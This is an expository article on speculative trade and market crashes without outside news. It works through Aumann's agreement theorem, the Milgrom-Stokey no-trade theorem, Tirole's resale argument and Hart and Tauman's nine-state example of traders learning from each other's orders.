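# Speculative trade and market crashes without outside news: the Hart and Tauman model and the debate over disagreement

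## The puzzle of crashes without news, and the ideas needed to study it

Economists usually explain a sharp fall in share prices by news from outside the market, such as a war, a bank failure or a run of bad earnings, but some falls are hard to explain this way. In October 1987 Wall Street lost over 20% of its value in a single day, and Hart and Tauman (1997), in *Market Crashes Without External Shocks*, saw no event in the days before that could justify such a drop. The puzzle is whether a market can fall sharply when nothing outside it has changed.

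Economists have given four answers. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, showed that rational traders who interpret evidence the same way have no reason to speculate on their private information, which leaves no speculative trading that could lead to a crash. Hart and Tauman (2004), in the *Journal of Business*, argue that traders learn by watching each other, and that this learning can go on for days with no visible effect before it turns a buyer into a seller. Harris and Raviv (1993), in *Differences of Opinion Make a Horse Race*, assume that everyone sees the same public news but interprets it differently. Hong and Stein (1999), in *Differences of Opinion, Rational Arbitrage and Market Crashes*, argue that disagreement causes a crash only when combined with something else, such as a limit on trading that keeps the pessimists' information hidden until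 prices start to fall.

These four answers do not all concern the same quantity. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem is about trade, and in their model prices can change while nobody trades. Harris and Raviv mainly want to explain trading volume and how it moves with prices. So an argument against one answer is not necessarily an argument for another.

### Speculation, shocks, short sales and crashes

Speculative trade is trade that people make only because they hold different beliefs and each expects to gain from the difference. A farmer who sells wheat futures to protect his income, or a retired couple who sell shares to pay for a new roof, may not disagree with anyone. Tirole's *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* (1982) lists the main uses of the word "speculation": betting on differences in belief, passing risk to people more willing to bear it, and paying more for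 an asset because one can resell it. To isolate the betting, he defines a "purely speculative" market as one in which the traders' gains and losses sum to zero and nobody's existing position is correlated with the asset's return, so nobody can use the market as insurance. Werner's survey *Understanding Speculative Bubbles* (2026) uses "speculative trade" for buying in order to resell, which is narrower in one way because two people can bet on a belief once and never resell anything.

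An external shock is new information, or any other change, that reaches the market from outside. Hart and Tauman's model has no such shocks. Its traders receive no news, no irrelevant signals (which economists call sunspots), and no messages from each other, and they do not coordinate. After the first day, they learn only from what they see happen in the market.

To sell short, a trader borrows a share, sells it and buys it back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. A short-sale constraint is any limit on doing this. In practice, as Werner notes, the seller must find a broker willing to lend the shares and post substantial collateral. Theorists mostly replace these details with a rule that nobody can hold fewer than zero shares. Either way, an optimist can buy, but a pessimist who owns no shares can only stay away, so the price reflects the optimists' opinions more than the pessimists'.

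Hong and Stein define a price crash as an unusually large fall in prices that occurs without a correspondingly large public news event and affects a whole class of stocks together, not just one company's. Hart and Tauman use "crash" for something simpler, the day on which a buyer becomes a seller and everyone wants to sell. Their model does not include the price.

Hong and Stein's condition is about *public* news, so a fall in prices can meet it and still have a cause outside the market. For example, if a large fund has to sell its shares to pay a private legal settlement, prices may drop with nothing in the newspapers. The lack of a matching headline therefore doesn't establish that a fall had no external shock behind it.

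### States, partitions and posteriors

All four answers depend on what traders know and what they know about each other. Economists have a standard way of writing this down, which a small example can show.

An airline will make a loss next quarter only if demand for seats is weak and fuel is dear. There are four possibilities:

| State | Demand | Fuel | Prior probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
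| 1 | strong | cheap | 0.3 | profit |
| 2 | strong | dear | 0.4 | profit |
| 3 | weak | cheap | 0.1 | profit |
| 4 | weak | dear | 0.2 | loss |

Each row is a state of the world, a complete description of how things might be. Exactly one state is true. An event is a set of states. "The airline makes a loss" is the event that contains only state 4.

Ruth has seen the booking figures, so she knows whether demand is strong or weak, but she knows nothing about fuel. Her information divides the four states into two blocks, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which form her information partition. She knows which block contains the true state, but not which state in that block it is. Omar has seen the fuel contracts but not the bookings, so his partition is {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Each knows what kind of document the other has read, but not what it said.

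A prior is the probability a person gives to an event before receiving information, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The posterior equals the prior probability of the part of the event inside the person's block, divided by the prior probability of the whole block. If the true state is 4, Ruth's block is {3, 4}, so her posterior for a loss is 0.2 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2/3. Omar's block is {2, 4}, so his posterior is 0.2 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 1/3.

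Ruth and Omar started from the same probabilities, and neither has made a mistake. They disagree because they have read different documents. The common prior assumption is that all disagreement is like this, so that everyone starts from the same probabilities and differs only in what they have since learned.

### Mutual and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if, in addition, everyone knows that it is mutual knowledge, everyone knows this further fact too, and the chain never stops.

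The airline has at least one problem in states 2, 3 and 4. That it has a problem is mutual knowledge, because Ruth knows that demand is weak and Omar knows that fuel is expensive. But Ruth cannot rule out state 3, in which Omar would have learned that fuel was cheap and would think the airline might have no problem. She therefore does not know that Omar knows. Omar likewise does not know that Ruth knows, because he cannot rule out state 2, in which demand is strong.

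Following such chains by hand soon becomes unmanageable, but Aumann (1976) gave a shortcut in *Agreeing to Disagree*. One state is reachable from another if a sequence of steps connects them, where each step stays inside a single block of one person's partition. Ruth's block connects state 4 to state 3, and Omar's block connects state 3 to state 1. State 1 is therefore reachable from state 4, even though both people know that state 1 is not the true state when the true state is 4.

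Grouping the states reachable from each other gives a new partition, called the *meet*, or finest common coarsening, of the original two. Every block of the meet is a union of whole blocks of Ruth's partition and also a union of whole blocks of Omar's, and no partition with smaller blocks has that property. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds at every state in the block of the meet that contains the true state. In the airline example, the meet is one block holding all four states, so only the set-up itself is common knowledge between Ruth and Omar.

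Now suppose the airline's chief executive announces, with both of them in the room, that the company has at least one problem. Neither of them learns anything about the airline. Ruth's posterior is still 2/3 and Omar's is still 1/3, so an outsider who could see only the two posteriors would notice nothing. But both can now distinguish state 1 from the other states, because in state 1 there would have been no announcement. Ruth's partition becomes {1}, {2}, {3, 4}, Omar's becomes {1}, {3}, {2, 4}, and the meet becomes {1} and {2, 3, 4}. It is now common knowledge that the airline has at least one problem.

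Such a change can matter a great deal later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells a puzzle in which some diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the others' faces but not their own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped themselves. If two diners are messy, each sees the other's face and already knows that the announcement is true, so neither wipes at the first ring. But a lone messy diner would have seen only clean faces and wiped at the first ring. When the other doesn't wipe, each of the two works out that there must be a second messy face and that it is their own, so both wipe at the second ring. With *k* messy diners, nobody wipes for the first *k* − 1 rings, and all *k* wipe at the next one.

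### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann used the meet to prove that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal. This holds no matter how much their information differs.

The proof takes a few lines. Let *A* be the event, *p* the common prior, and *M* the block of the meet that contains the true state. If it is common knowledge that Ruth's posterior for *A* is *q*, then her posterior is *q* at every state in *M*. Now *M* is a union of whole blocks of her partition, *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, which do not overlap, and in each of them

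*p*(*A* ∩ *R*ⱼ) = *q* × *p*(*R*ⱼ).

Adding these equations over all the blocks gives *p*(*A* ∩ *M*) = *q* × *p*(*M*), so *q* is the probability of *A* given *M*, however Ruth's information divides *M*. The same steps with Omar's blocks show that his posterior is also the probability of *A* given *M*, so the two posteriors are equal.

For each person, the probability of *A* given *M* is a weighted average of that person's posteriors over the blocks inside *M*, so a posterior that is constant across *M* must equal that probability. In the airline example, *M* after the announcement is {2, 3, 4}, with total probability 0.7, and the probability of a loss given *M* is 0.2/0.7, or 2/7. Ruth's posterior is 0 on {2} and 2/3 on {3, 4}; weighted by 0.4 and 0.3, these average to 2/7. Omar's is 0 on {3} and 1/3 on {2, 4}; weighted by 0.1 and 0.6, these also average to 2/7. Ruth and Omar can still disagree,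 because their posteriors vary across *M* and so are not common knowledge.

Aumann gives an example in which two people know each other's posteriors but still disagree. There are four equally likely states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. One person's partition is {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}, the other's is {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*d*}, the event is {*a*, *d*}, and the true state is *a*. The first person's posterior is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But the second person cannot rule out state *c*, where the first would be unsure whether the second's posterior was 1/3 or 1. The posteriors are therefore not common knowledge, so the two people can continue to disagree.

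The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of a common prior. Aumann credits the argument for this assumption to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was not sure his result supported that argument. He observed that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily, though they may also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people's posteriors differ, either the posteriors are not common knowledge or the priors differ.

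Most of the debate over crashes can be sorted by which option an economist takes. Hart and Tauman rely on a lack of common knowledge. Harris and Raviv rely on different priors. They say their traders share prior beliefs, but the traders disagree about what a signal implies, and this amounts to a difference in priors in Aumann's framework, where a state describes the signals as well as the asset.

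The theorem leaves open how posteriors become common knowledge. The obvious way is conversation. If Ruth tells Omar that her posterior is 2/3, he can infer that demand is weak, and since he already knows that fuel is expensive, he becomes certain of a loss. If he tells her that his was 1/3, she becomes certain too. Both end at 1, well above either starting posterior, so agreement need not lie between the two. Aumann gives an example with the same starting numbers that does end in the middle. Two people who know nothing about a coin's bias each toss it once in private. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. After comparing posteriors, both put it at 1/2.

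Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, studied this process in general. They proved that, with finitely many states, two people who keep announcing and revising their posteriors must agree after finitely many steps. But they may not agree on the answer they would have reached by pooling what they know. For example, suppose two people each see one of two fair coins, and the event is that the coins match. Each announces 1/2 whatever they have seen, so the announcements reveal nothing, and they agree on 1/2 even though they could tell whether the coins match by pooling what they saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also show that such cases are rare. In this example, if the coins had even a slight known bias, the announcements would reveal what each person saw.

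Another of their findings matters more for markets. For any number *n*, they could construct a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting posteriors for *n* − 1 steps and agree only at step *n*. Each repetition is informative because it rules out states in which the speaker would have said something else. In Aumann's four-state example, the first person opens with 1/2, which reveals nothing because they would say it in any state. The second says 1/3, which rules out *d*. The first then says 1/2 again, which rules out *c*, where they would now have said 0. That leaves *a* and *b*, and the second person moves to 1/2.

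*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) goes further and shows that almost any finite exchange of opinions could be the opening of a perfectly rational conversation. The only exception is an exchange in which someone claims certainty and the next speaker does not agree at once. Two people could both put the probability of an event at 1/4 several times and then both jump to 3/4, without any new fact reaching either of them. Hart and Tauman adapted one of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's 1982 examples so that the traders say nothing and learn only from the day's trading.

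## The first view: traders who share a way of reading evidence have no reason to speculate

An offer to trade reveals something about what the person making it knows. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) applies this to a single sale. A buyer will pay a price *p* only if she thinks the asset is worth more than *p* even though the seller is willing to sell it. A seller who understands this does at least as well by keeping the asset, so no sale takes place.

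Milgrom and Stokey turned this reasoning into a theorem for any number of traders and any way of organising a market. They begin with a grain trader who receives a private crop report halfway through the growing season. He could use it to speculate in grain futures, or assume that prices already reflect so much information that his own is worthless. The theorem gives conditions under which the report gives him no reason to trade, even if it is accurate and nobody else has seen it.

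### The assumptions

Milgrom and Stokey split each state of the world into two parts, an outcome θ and a signal *x*. The outcome is whatever affects people's wealth or tastes directly, such as the size of the harvest. The signal matters only as evidence about the outcome, as a crop report does. The theorem covers trades whose payments depend only on the outcome, such as a contract that pays $100 if the harvest fails. It rests on four assumptions.

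All traders are at least weakly risk-averse, which means that they never prefer a gamble to receiving its average payout for certain.

The starting allocation is efficient, meaning that before any signals arrive, no trade of this sort could make one person better off, by that person's own estimate, without making somebody else worse off. An earlier round of trading would bring this about if markets were complete, that is, if people could buy and sell a contract for every possible outcome. Brunnermeier (2007) explains in *Asset Pricing under Asymmetric Information* that this kind of efficiency requires the allocation to insure risk-averse people as well as possible across states. The farmer has already sold part of his crop forward, and people who expect a bad harvest have already bet with people who expect a good one, so nobody has a reason to trade for insurance or over an old disagreement.

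Beliefs are concordant, so all the traders agree on how likely each signal is given each outcome:

*p*₁(*x* | θ) = *p*₂(*x* | θ) = ... = *p*ₙ(*x* | θ).

Traders with concordant beliefs may still disagree about how likely an outcome is. One trader may put the chance of a failed harvest at 20% and another at 60%. Their beliefs are concordant if they agree on how often a gloomy report comes before each outcome, for example before 80% of failed harvests and 10% of good ones. A common prior would also require them to agree on the chance of a failed harvest, so concordance is the weaker assumption. Morris (2009), in *Trade and Information*, describes concordance as an agreed interpretation of signals.

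Finally, at the time of trading it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that every trader weakly prefers it to no trade, given everything that trader knows. Milgrom and Stokey derive this from voluntary trade and rational expectations. Rational expectations means that traders learn all they can from the market and correctly believe that the others do too.

By Theorem 1, every trader is indifferent between trading and not trading under these assumptions. If all the traders are strictly risk-averse, they do not trade.

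### The proof

Suppose, to the contrary, that somebody strictly gains from an acceptable trade *t*. Let *M* again be the block of the meet that contains the true state. Since it is common knowledge that everyone accepts *t*, everyone would accept it at every state in *M*.

Before any signals arrived, the traders could have considered a plan to carry out *t* if the true state lies in *M* and to do nothing otherwise. *M* is a union of whole blocks of each trader's partition, and in each of those blocks the trader expects to do at least as well with *t* as without it. Averaging over the blocks, as in Aumann's proof, shows that before learning anything, every trader would have weakly preferred the plan to no trade, and at least one would have strictly preferred it.

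This does not yet contradict the efficient start, which rules out only improvements that depend on the outcome alone. Whether the state lies in *M* may also depend on the signal. We can therefore replace the plan with a smaller trade that pays *t*(θ) × *p*(*M* | θ) in outcome θ. For example, if *t* pays a trader $100 when the harvest fails, and the chance of being in *M* given a failed harvest is 30%, the smaller trade pays that trader $30 whenever the harvest fails.

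Risk-averse traders like a certain $30 at least as much as a 30% chance of $100. Payments still balance when certain amounts replace risky promises, because traders with concordant beliefs agree on the 30%. If the person paying thought the chance was only 20%, he would value the same promise at $20, and no single payment could replace it for both sides.

The smaller trade depends only on the outcome, and people could have made it before any signals arrived. Everyone weakly prefers it to no trade, and somebody strictly prefers it. But no such trade exists when the starting allocation is efficient, so nobody can strictly gain from *t*.

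If the traders are strictly risk-averse, *t* must also be zero. A strictly risk-averse trader who is indifferent between two positions prefers the position halfway between them. So if *t* were not zero, half of the smaller trade would strictly improve on the starting allocation, which is again impossible.

Tirole has a shorter proof for a purely speculative market with a common prior. Nobody has to trade, so each trader's expected gain is at least zero. The gains must sum to zero, so each one is exactly zero. He gives the example of a seminar speaker who states a proposition and offers to bet on it. Listeners who know nothing about the matter will not bet against someone who has worked on it. Those who accept will have a counterexample in mind, so the speaker should not want to bet with them. Milgrom and Stokey report that the economist Milton Harris called their result the Groucho Marx theorem,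 after Groucho's joke about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member.

### A bet with five signals

Milgrom and Stokey use an example to show how much depends on common knowledge. The example has two outcomes, five possible signals and two traders, here again called Ruth and Omar. The traders share the prior probabilities in the second and third columns of the table. The last column shows how many times as likely each signal is in outcome 1 as in outcome 2.

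| Signal | With outcome 1 | With outcome 2 | Chance of outcome 1 given the signal | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1/4 |

Neither sees the signal exactly. Ruth's partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5}, and Omar's is {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}. Somebody proposes a bet in which Omar pays Ruth a dollar in outcome 1 and Ruth pays Omar a dollar in outcome 2.

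Suppose the signal is 3. Ruth knows it is 3 or 4, so her probability for outcome 1 is 0.20/0.30, or 2/3. Omar knows it is 2 or 3, so his probability for outcome 2 is also 0.20/0.30, or 2/3. If they consider only their own information, both accept the bet. But anyone who saw the exact signal would know the chances were even.

Ruth and Omar still want to bet after each considers what they could learn from the other's acceptance. If the signal is 3, Omar gives himself a 2/3 chance of winning and accepts. If it is 4, he knows only that it is 4 or 5, gives himself a chance of 0.25/0.45, or 5/9, and also accepts. Ruth therefore learns nothing new from his acceptance. Omar reasons in the same way about signals 2 and 3.

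With rational expectations, the bet fails first at the two ends of the table and then at the signals next to them. At signal 1 Omar knows the signal and refuses, because his chance of winning is only 0.2. So if Ruth sees {1, 2} and Omar accepts, the signal must be 2, where her chance of winning is 0.25. She should therefore refuse whenever she sees {1, 2}. At signal 5 Ruth knows the signal and refuses. So if Omar sees {4, 5} and Ruth accepts, the signal must be 4, where his chance is 0.25, and he should refuse as well.

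That leaves signal 3. Ruth, who sees {3, 4}, now knows that Omar would refuse at 4, so the bet can take place only at 3, where her chance of winning is one half. Omar reaches the same conclusion from {2, 3}. If they care only about their average winnings, they are indifferent to the bet, but if they are even slightly risk-averse, both decline.

In the naive version of the story, Ruth and Omar each know at signal 3 that the other would accept. But Ruth does not know that Omar knows she would accept, because she cannot rule out signal 4. At signal 4, Omar could not rule out signal 5, where she would refuse. The theorem requires common knowledge, not just mutual knowledge, that the bet is acceptable. That condition fails here because all five signals lie in a single block of the meet and somebody refuses at two of them.

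### Prices can move while nobody trades

Earlier economists had argued that one person could profit from private information because one person is too small to move the market. Milgrom and Stokey reply that if traders have rational expectations, even one trader's attempt to trade on new information moves the price until the profit is gone.

Their second theorem describes how far prices move. Let *q*(θ) be the price, before any signals arrive, of a claim that pays one dollar in outcome θ. After the traders receive their private signals, there is always an equilibrium in which the new price is

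*q̂*(θ) = *q*(θ) × *p*(all the traders' signals together | θ).

Only relative prices matter, so the price of a claim on outcome 1, relative to a claim on outcome 2, is multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the pooled information. Ruth's and Omar's partitions together identify the signal exactly, so at signal 2 this relative price falls to a third of what it was. If each claim cost 50 cents before, and the two prices still add up to a dollar, the claim on outcome 1 now costs 25 cents.

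Before seeing the new price, Ruth gives outcome 1 a probability of 5/9 and Omar gives it 1/3. From the price change, both can work out that the signal was 2, and both lower their estimates to 1/4. The claim has lost half its value without any public news or trade. A large enough fall of this kind across a whole class of stocks would meet Hong and Stein's definition of a crash.

In other equilibria, prices may not reveal everything the traders know. Milgrom and Stokey's third theorem shows that even then the price change "swamps" each trader's private signal, meaning that a trader who remembers how prices have changed can forget the signal and still hold the same beliefs. The theorem assumes that every trader is strictly risk-averse, has smooth preferences and initially has some of every good in every outcome.

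At a trader's optimum, the ratio of the prices of two outcomes equals the trader's odds on them multiplied by the ratio of what an extra dollar would be worth to the trader in each. If nobody trades, the worth of an extra dollar in each outcome stays the same, so every trader's odds must have changed by the same factor as the relative price. This holds whatever a trader's wealth, tastes or opinion about the outcome, so all traders can interpret the price change without knowing anything about each other.

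But Milgrom and Stokey call two questions disturbing. Why would anyone gather information they cannot profit from? And how does information reach prices if informed traders do not trade and ignore their own signals? They say a satisfactory answer would need a model of how prices form, but their theorem applies to any such model with rational expectations.

### When public news causes trade

Public announcements need a separate argument, because when everyone sees the signal nobody learns anything from another person's offer. Milgrom and Stokey show that, with an efficient start and smooth preferences, an announcement *x* causes no further trade if and only if all the traders share the same ratio

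*p*(*x* | θ) / *p*(*x* | θ′)

for every signal and every pair of outcomes θ and θ′. They can disagree about how likely the announcement was, as long as they agree on how much likelier it is in one outcome than in another.

Suppose a central bank cuts interest rates. One investor thinks the bank makes such a cut before 60% of recessions and 20% of the time otherwise. Another thinks the figures are 30% and 10%. Both triple their odds of a recession. The price of a claim that pays in a recession also triples relative to the price of one that pays if there is no recession, so neither investor wants to trade. This is true even if one initially thought a recession very likely and the other thought it very unlikely, because they already traded on that difference in the earlier round.

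A third investor thinks the bank is equally likely to make such a cut whether or not a recession is coming, so her odds of a recession do not change. The first two now want more protection against a recession at the old price, and she is happy to sell it to them. Disagreement about what a signal seen by everyone implies for an asset's value is called differing interpretation, and models such as Harris and Raviv's start from it.

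The condition does not depend on the size of the news. If everyone reads a shocking announcement the same way, it changes prices a great deal but causes no trade, while a minor announcement can cause a lot of trade if people read it differently. But heavy trading after an announcement does not prove that people disagree about it. If they could not insure against some risk beforehand, they may be trading because the news changed what insurance they need.

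### Buying in order to resell

In a market that reopens every day, people may buy an asset they think is overpriced because they expect to resell it. An asset's hold-forever value to a trader is what that trader would pay if they could never resell it. The resale premium is the part of the price above every trader's hold-forever value. Tirole asked whether this premium can exist when risk-neutral traders have a common prior but different private information about future dividends.

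If trading ends on a known date, the price cannot exceed what the asset is worth to someone who must hold it forever. Anyone who buys on the last date can never resell, so they will pay no more than that. Buyers one date earlier know this, so they will not pay more either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier date.

If trading has no last date, a premium can survive among traders who plan only one period ahead. In Tirole's example, a stock pays a dividend of 1 every period, and money one period away is worth half as much as money now. The hold-forever value is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, but two traders pass the stock back and forth at prices of 2, 3, 5, 9 and so on. Each purchase looks fair to the buyer. The one who pays 2, for example, collects a dividend of 1 and resells for 3 in the next period, and that total of 4 is worth 2 now.

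The problem appears when the traders plan further ahead. The original owner can sell at 2 and never return, which gives her 2. The other trader can buy at 2, sell at 3 after collecting the dividend and then quit, which gives him a net gain of zero. Together they would have 2, but the stock's dividends are worth only 1. Both plans can't succeed, because each requires someone else to end up holding the stock and there are only two traders. Tirole proves that when a finite number of traders each maximise their total expected gain over all future periods, the price equals everyone's hold-forever value. This is true with or without short-sale constraints, but it need not hold if there is an endless supply of new buyers, because each generation could then sell to the next.

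He also gives an example from the economist David Kreps in which a slight failure of inference restores the premium. Two fair coins have sides marked 0 and 1, and each of two traders sees a different coin. The next dividend is the sum of the two coins, and the price is 21/16 whenever at least one coin shows 1. Suppose the first trader's coin shows 0 and the second's shows 1. The first trader can infer the other coin from the price, values the stock at only 17/16 and holds none of it. The second trader cannot tell whether the first trader's coin shows 0 or 1, and holds the stock at 21/16 even though its hold-forever value to him is 20/16. The second trader has learned what he can from the price but has not considered why a better-informed trader is leaving him the whole stock.

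Tirole did not think his result described every market. He noted that stamps, coins, paintings and diamonds seem to sell consistently for more than their hold-forever value, and he called for more research into bubbles based on non-rational behaviour.

### Ways round the theorem

People trade far more than the theorem allows. Serrano-Padial (2010), in *no trade theorems*, treats explaining the high volume of trade in financial markets as the main challenge that such results pose. Economists have mostly responded by dropping one of the theorem's assumptions.

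Some economists add traders with other motives, often called noise or liquidity traders. Dow and Gorton explain that the money these traders lose on average pays for the informed traders' research. Others drop the assumption of complete markets. In *Information, trade and incomplete markets*, Blume, Coury and Easley (2006) show that new information almost always causes trade if securities do not cover every relevant risk. Others assume different priors, and in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, Morris (1994) worked out which differences permit trade. Others limit the traders' reasoning. In *Financial markets where traders neglect the informational content of prices*, Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos (2019) model traders who trade more because they do not fully appreciate what prices reveal about other people's information.

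Neeman (1996), in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, shows that perfectly rational traders may also trade if they have even slight doubts about each other's rationality, and that the volume of trade can then be arbitrarily large.

In an example from Morris's 2009 lecture, different priors lead to a bet. Alice has a private signal about which of two equally likely things will happen. She thinks it is right 3/4 of the time, and Bob thinks it is right 2/3 of the time. Bob will pay her $24 if her prediction is correct, and she will pay him $60 if it is wrong. Alice expects to gain 3/4 × 24 − 1/4 × 60 = $3, and Bob expects to gain 1/3 × 60 − 2/3 × 24 = $4. They bet even if each knows exactly what the other believes, because they disagree about how accurate the signal is, which means their beliefs are not concordant. According to Gagnon-Bartsch in *Disagreement, Information,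 and Trade*, the direction of trade in such cases depends on the disagreement and not on the private information. If the parties swapped what they knew, trade in the same direction could still benefit both.

Researchers disagree about whether different priors are enough by themselves to make speculative trade possible. Gizatulina and Hellman (2019), in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, call the view that they are a widespread misperception. They prove that even with different priors, speculative trade is impossible as long as rationality is common knowledge, but becomes possible once one side assigns even a slight probability to the other being irrational. Since Alice and Bob both maximise their expected gains given their own beliefs, this result presumably rests on a stricter idea of rationality than Morris's.

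Private information can also prevent trade between people with different priors. If it is common knowledge that one trader always knows an asset's true value, nobody else should accept an offer from that trader. Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, shows that a weaker condition also prevents trade, namely that some trader would know if the value were at its highest or lowest possible level. His example is catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if, for instance, a hurricane strikes. People will buy them only because no scientist can predict the hurricane with certainty.

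Starting from a common prior may also limit how much the theorem proves. Morris cites a result by the economist Yossi Feinberg that, roughly, people's beliefs are consistent with a common prior exactly when they cannot have common knowledge that they are willing to bet with each other. If there was never a time when everyone had the same information, a common prior is only a way of describing people's present beliefs, and the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. Morris thinks the volume of trade is too large to explain without disagreement, and that economists need to relax the common prior. But he would keep the idea that it is rational to learn from other people's willingness to trade, because that idea does not depend on a common prior.

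### What the view implies about crashes

The reasoning behind the theorem suggests that in a crisis trade may stop even when both sides have a good reason to trade. In a model by Morris and the economist Hyun Song Shin, a buyer and a seller would each gain a little from a sale, but each fears that the other knows more about the asset's value. Suppose each would gain $1, and the buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that the seller knows the asset is worth $50 less than usual. She risks losing $49, so she should trade only if she thinks there is at least a 49.5% chance that an uninformed seller will trade too. If she raises her 1% estimate to 3%, she should not trade at all. Even at 1%, she may refuse if she suspects that sellers are more worried than she is.

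Morris suggests that something like this, along with bad incentives and the natural buyers' losses, helped to shut down the market for securities backed by loans in autumn 2008. People had treated all the top-rated securities as interchangeable. Once they lost confidence that others would keep doing so, trade could stop even in securities that had suffered no obvious losses.

The view implies that a large fall in prices should result from information. With a common prior and a finite number of far-sighted traders, there is no resale premium to collapse, and in Milgrom and Stokey's model relative prices change only when they reveal something about the outcome. The information can be private, so a crash without public news is consistent with the view. It can also be old, because prices may not reflect everything traders know, as in Tirole's market version of the matching-coins example. But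 somebody must have known something relevant to the asset's value, and other traders must have learned it. A fall in which nobody learned anything of that kind would count against the view, although an outsider who cannot observe traders' private information would find it hard to show that one had happened.

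## Hart and Tauman: a crash caused by traders watching each other

Private information can take days to pass from one trader to another, even if both reason perfectly and watch each other closely. Hart and Tauman based their model of a crash on this delay. They took the idea from Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, who in 1982 studied conversations in which two people must eventually agree but can first go any chosen number of rounds without either changing their opinion.

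An announcement rules out a state when it makes it common knowledge that the state is not the true one. With finitely many states, this can happen only finitely many times, so such a conversation must end. Once neither person's announcement rules anything out, both posteriors are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal. According to the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), reaching this point takes fewer steps than the total number of blocks in the two partitions.

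The two people's opinions can stay the same as they talk because an announcement may rule out only states that both had already excluded privately. Such an announcement changes what they know about each other, but not what they think about the event.

In Hart and Tauman's version, the two traders, Alice and Bob, each place an order to buy or sell every day instead of announcing their posteriors, and each sees the other's order. An order reveals less than an announced posterior because it shows only whether the posterior is above or below some cutoff, but it can still reveal enough to produce the same long standstill and sudden end.

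### Nine states and two traders

The example comes from the 1997 version of the paper, whose abstract Hart and Tauman kept almost word for word when they published it in 2004. There are nine equally likely states. In states 1, 5 and 9 something bad happens to a company, such as a fall in its earnings. The traders have these partitions:

| Trader | Information partition |
|---|---|
| Alice | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} |
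| Bob | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9} |

Both follow the same rule. They sell if their posterior for the bad event is 0.3 or more, and buy if it is less.

Suppose the true state is 1. Alice knows that it is 1, 2 or 3. One of these is bad, so her posterior is 1/3 and she sells. Bob knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so his posterior is 1/4 and he buys. This goes on for four days:

| Day | States not yet ruled out by common knowledge | Alice's posterior | Bob's posterior | Orders |
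|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 1/3 | 1/4 | Alice sells, Bob buys |
| 2 | 1 to 8 | 1/3 | 1/4 | Alice sells, Bob buys |
| 3 | 1 to 6 | 1/3 | 1/4 | Alice sells, Bob buys |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | Alice sells, Bob buys |
| 5 | 1 to 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | both sell |

To see why the second column shrinks, we need to ask what each trader would have done in the other states.

On day 1, Alice's order reveals nothing, because each of her blocks contains one bad state out of three and she would sell whatever the true state was. Bob would have been certain of the bad event in state 9 and sold, so his buying rules out state 9.

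Alice's sale on day 2 rules out states 7 and 8. In either state, she would have begun with {7, 8, 9}, and Bob's purchase would have removed state 9, the only bad one. Her posterior probability of a bad state would have dropped to 0, and she would have bought.

Bob buys on day 3, which rules out states 5 and 6. If the state were 5 or 6, he would have begun with {5, 6, 7, 8} and would now have only 5 and 6 left. His posterior would be 1/2, and he would have sold.

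If the state were 4, Alice would have begun with {4, 5, 6}, would know by day 4 that the state was 4, and would buy. She sells on day 4, so the state is not 4.

This exclusion is the first that matters to Bob. He removes state 4 from {1, 2, 3, 4}, which leaves one bad state out of three, and he sells on day 5.

Over the whole episode, Bob learns only one thing about the company, that the state is not 4, and Alice learns nothing new about it. Alice knew this fact from the start, and if she had told Bob on day 1, he would have wanted to sell at once. The crash therefore happens when a piece of private information finally reaches him. This fits Milgrom and Stokey's account, in which prices move when traders learn something that others already knew. Hart and Tauman add that the information can pass between traders for days without any visible sign. Alice places the same order every day, but Bob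 cannot learn anything useful from it until day 4, because until then she would have sold with either of the blocks he thinks she might have.

### Why both can know a fact without its being common knowledge

On day 1, both traders already know that the state is not 9. Bob's first purchase starts the process that ends in the crash, even though neither trader seems to learn anything from it.

It matters because the fact was not common knowledge. Bob cannot rule out state 4. In state 4, Alice could not rule out state 5. In state 5, Bob could not rule out state 8, and in state 8, Alice could not rule out state 9. Hart and Tauman work out where each level of knowledge holds:

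| Statement | States in which it is true |
|---|---|
| Alice knows that the state is not 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob knows that Alice knows it | 1 to 4 |
| Alice knows that Bob knows that Alice knows it | 1 to 3 |
| Bob knows that Alice knows that Bob knows that Alice knows it | none |

The last statement is false everywhere, so the fact is not common knowledge in any state. After Bob buys in plain view, it is.

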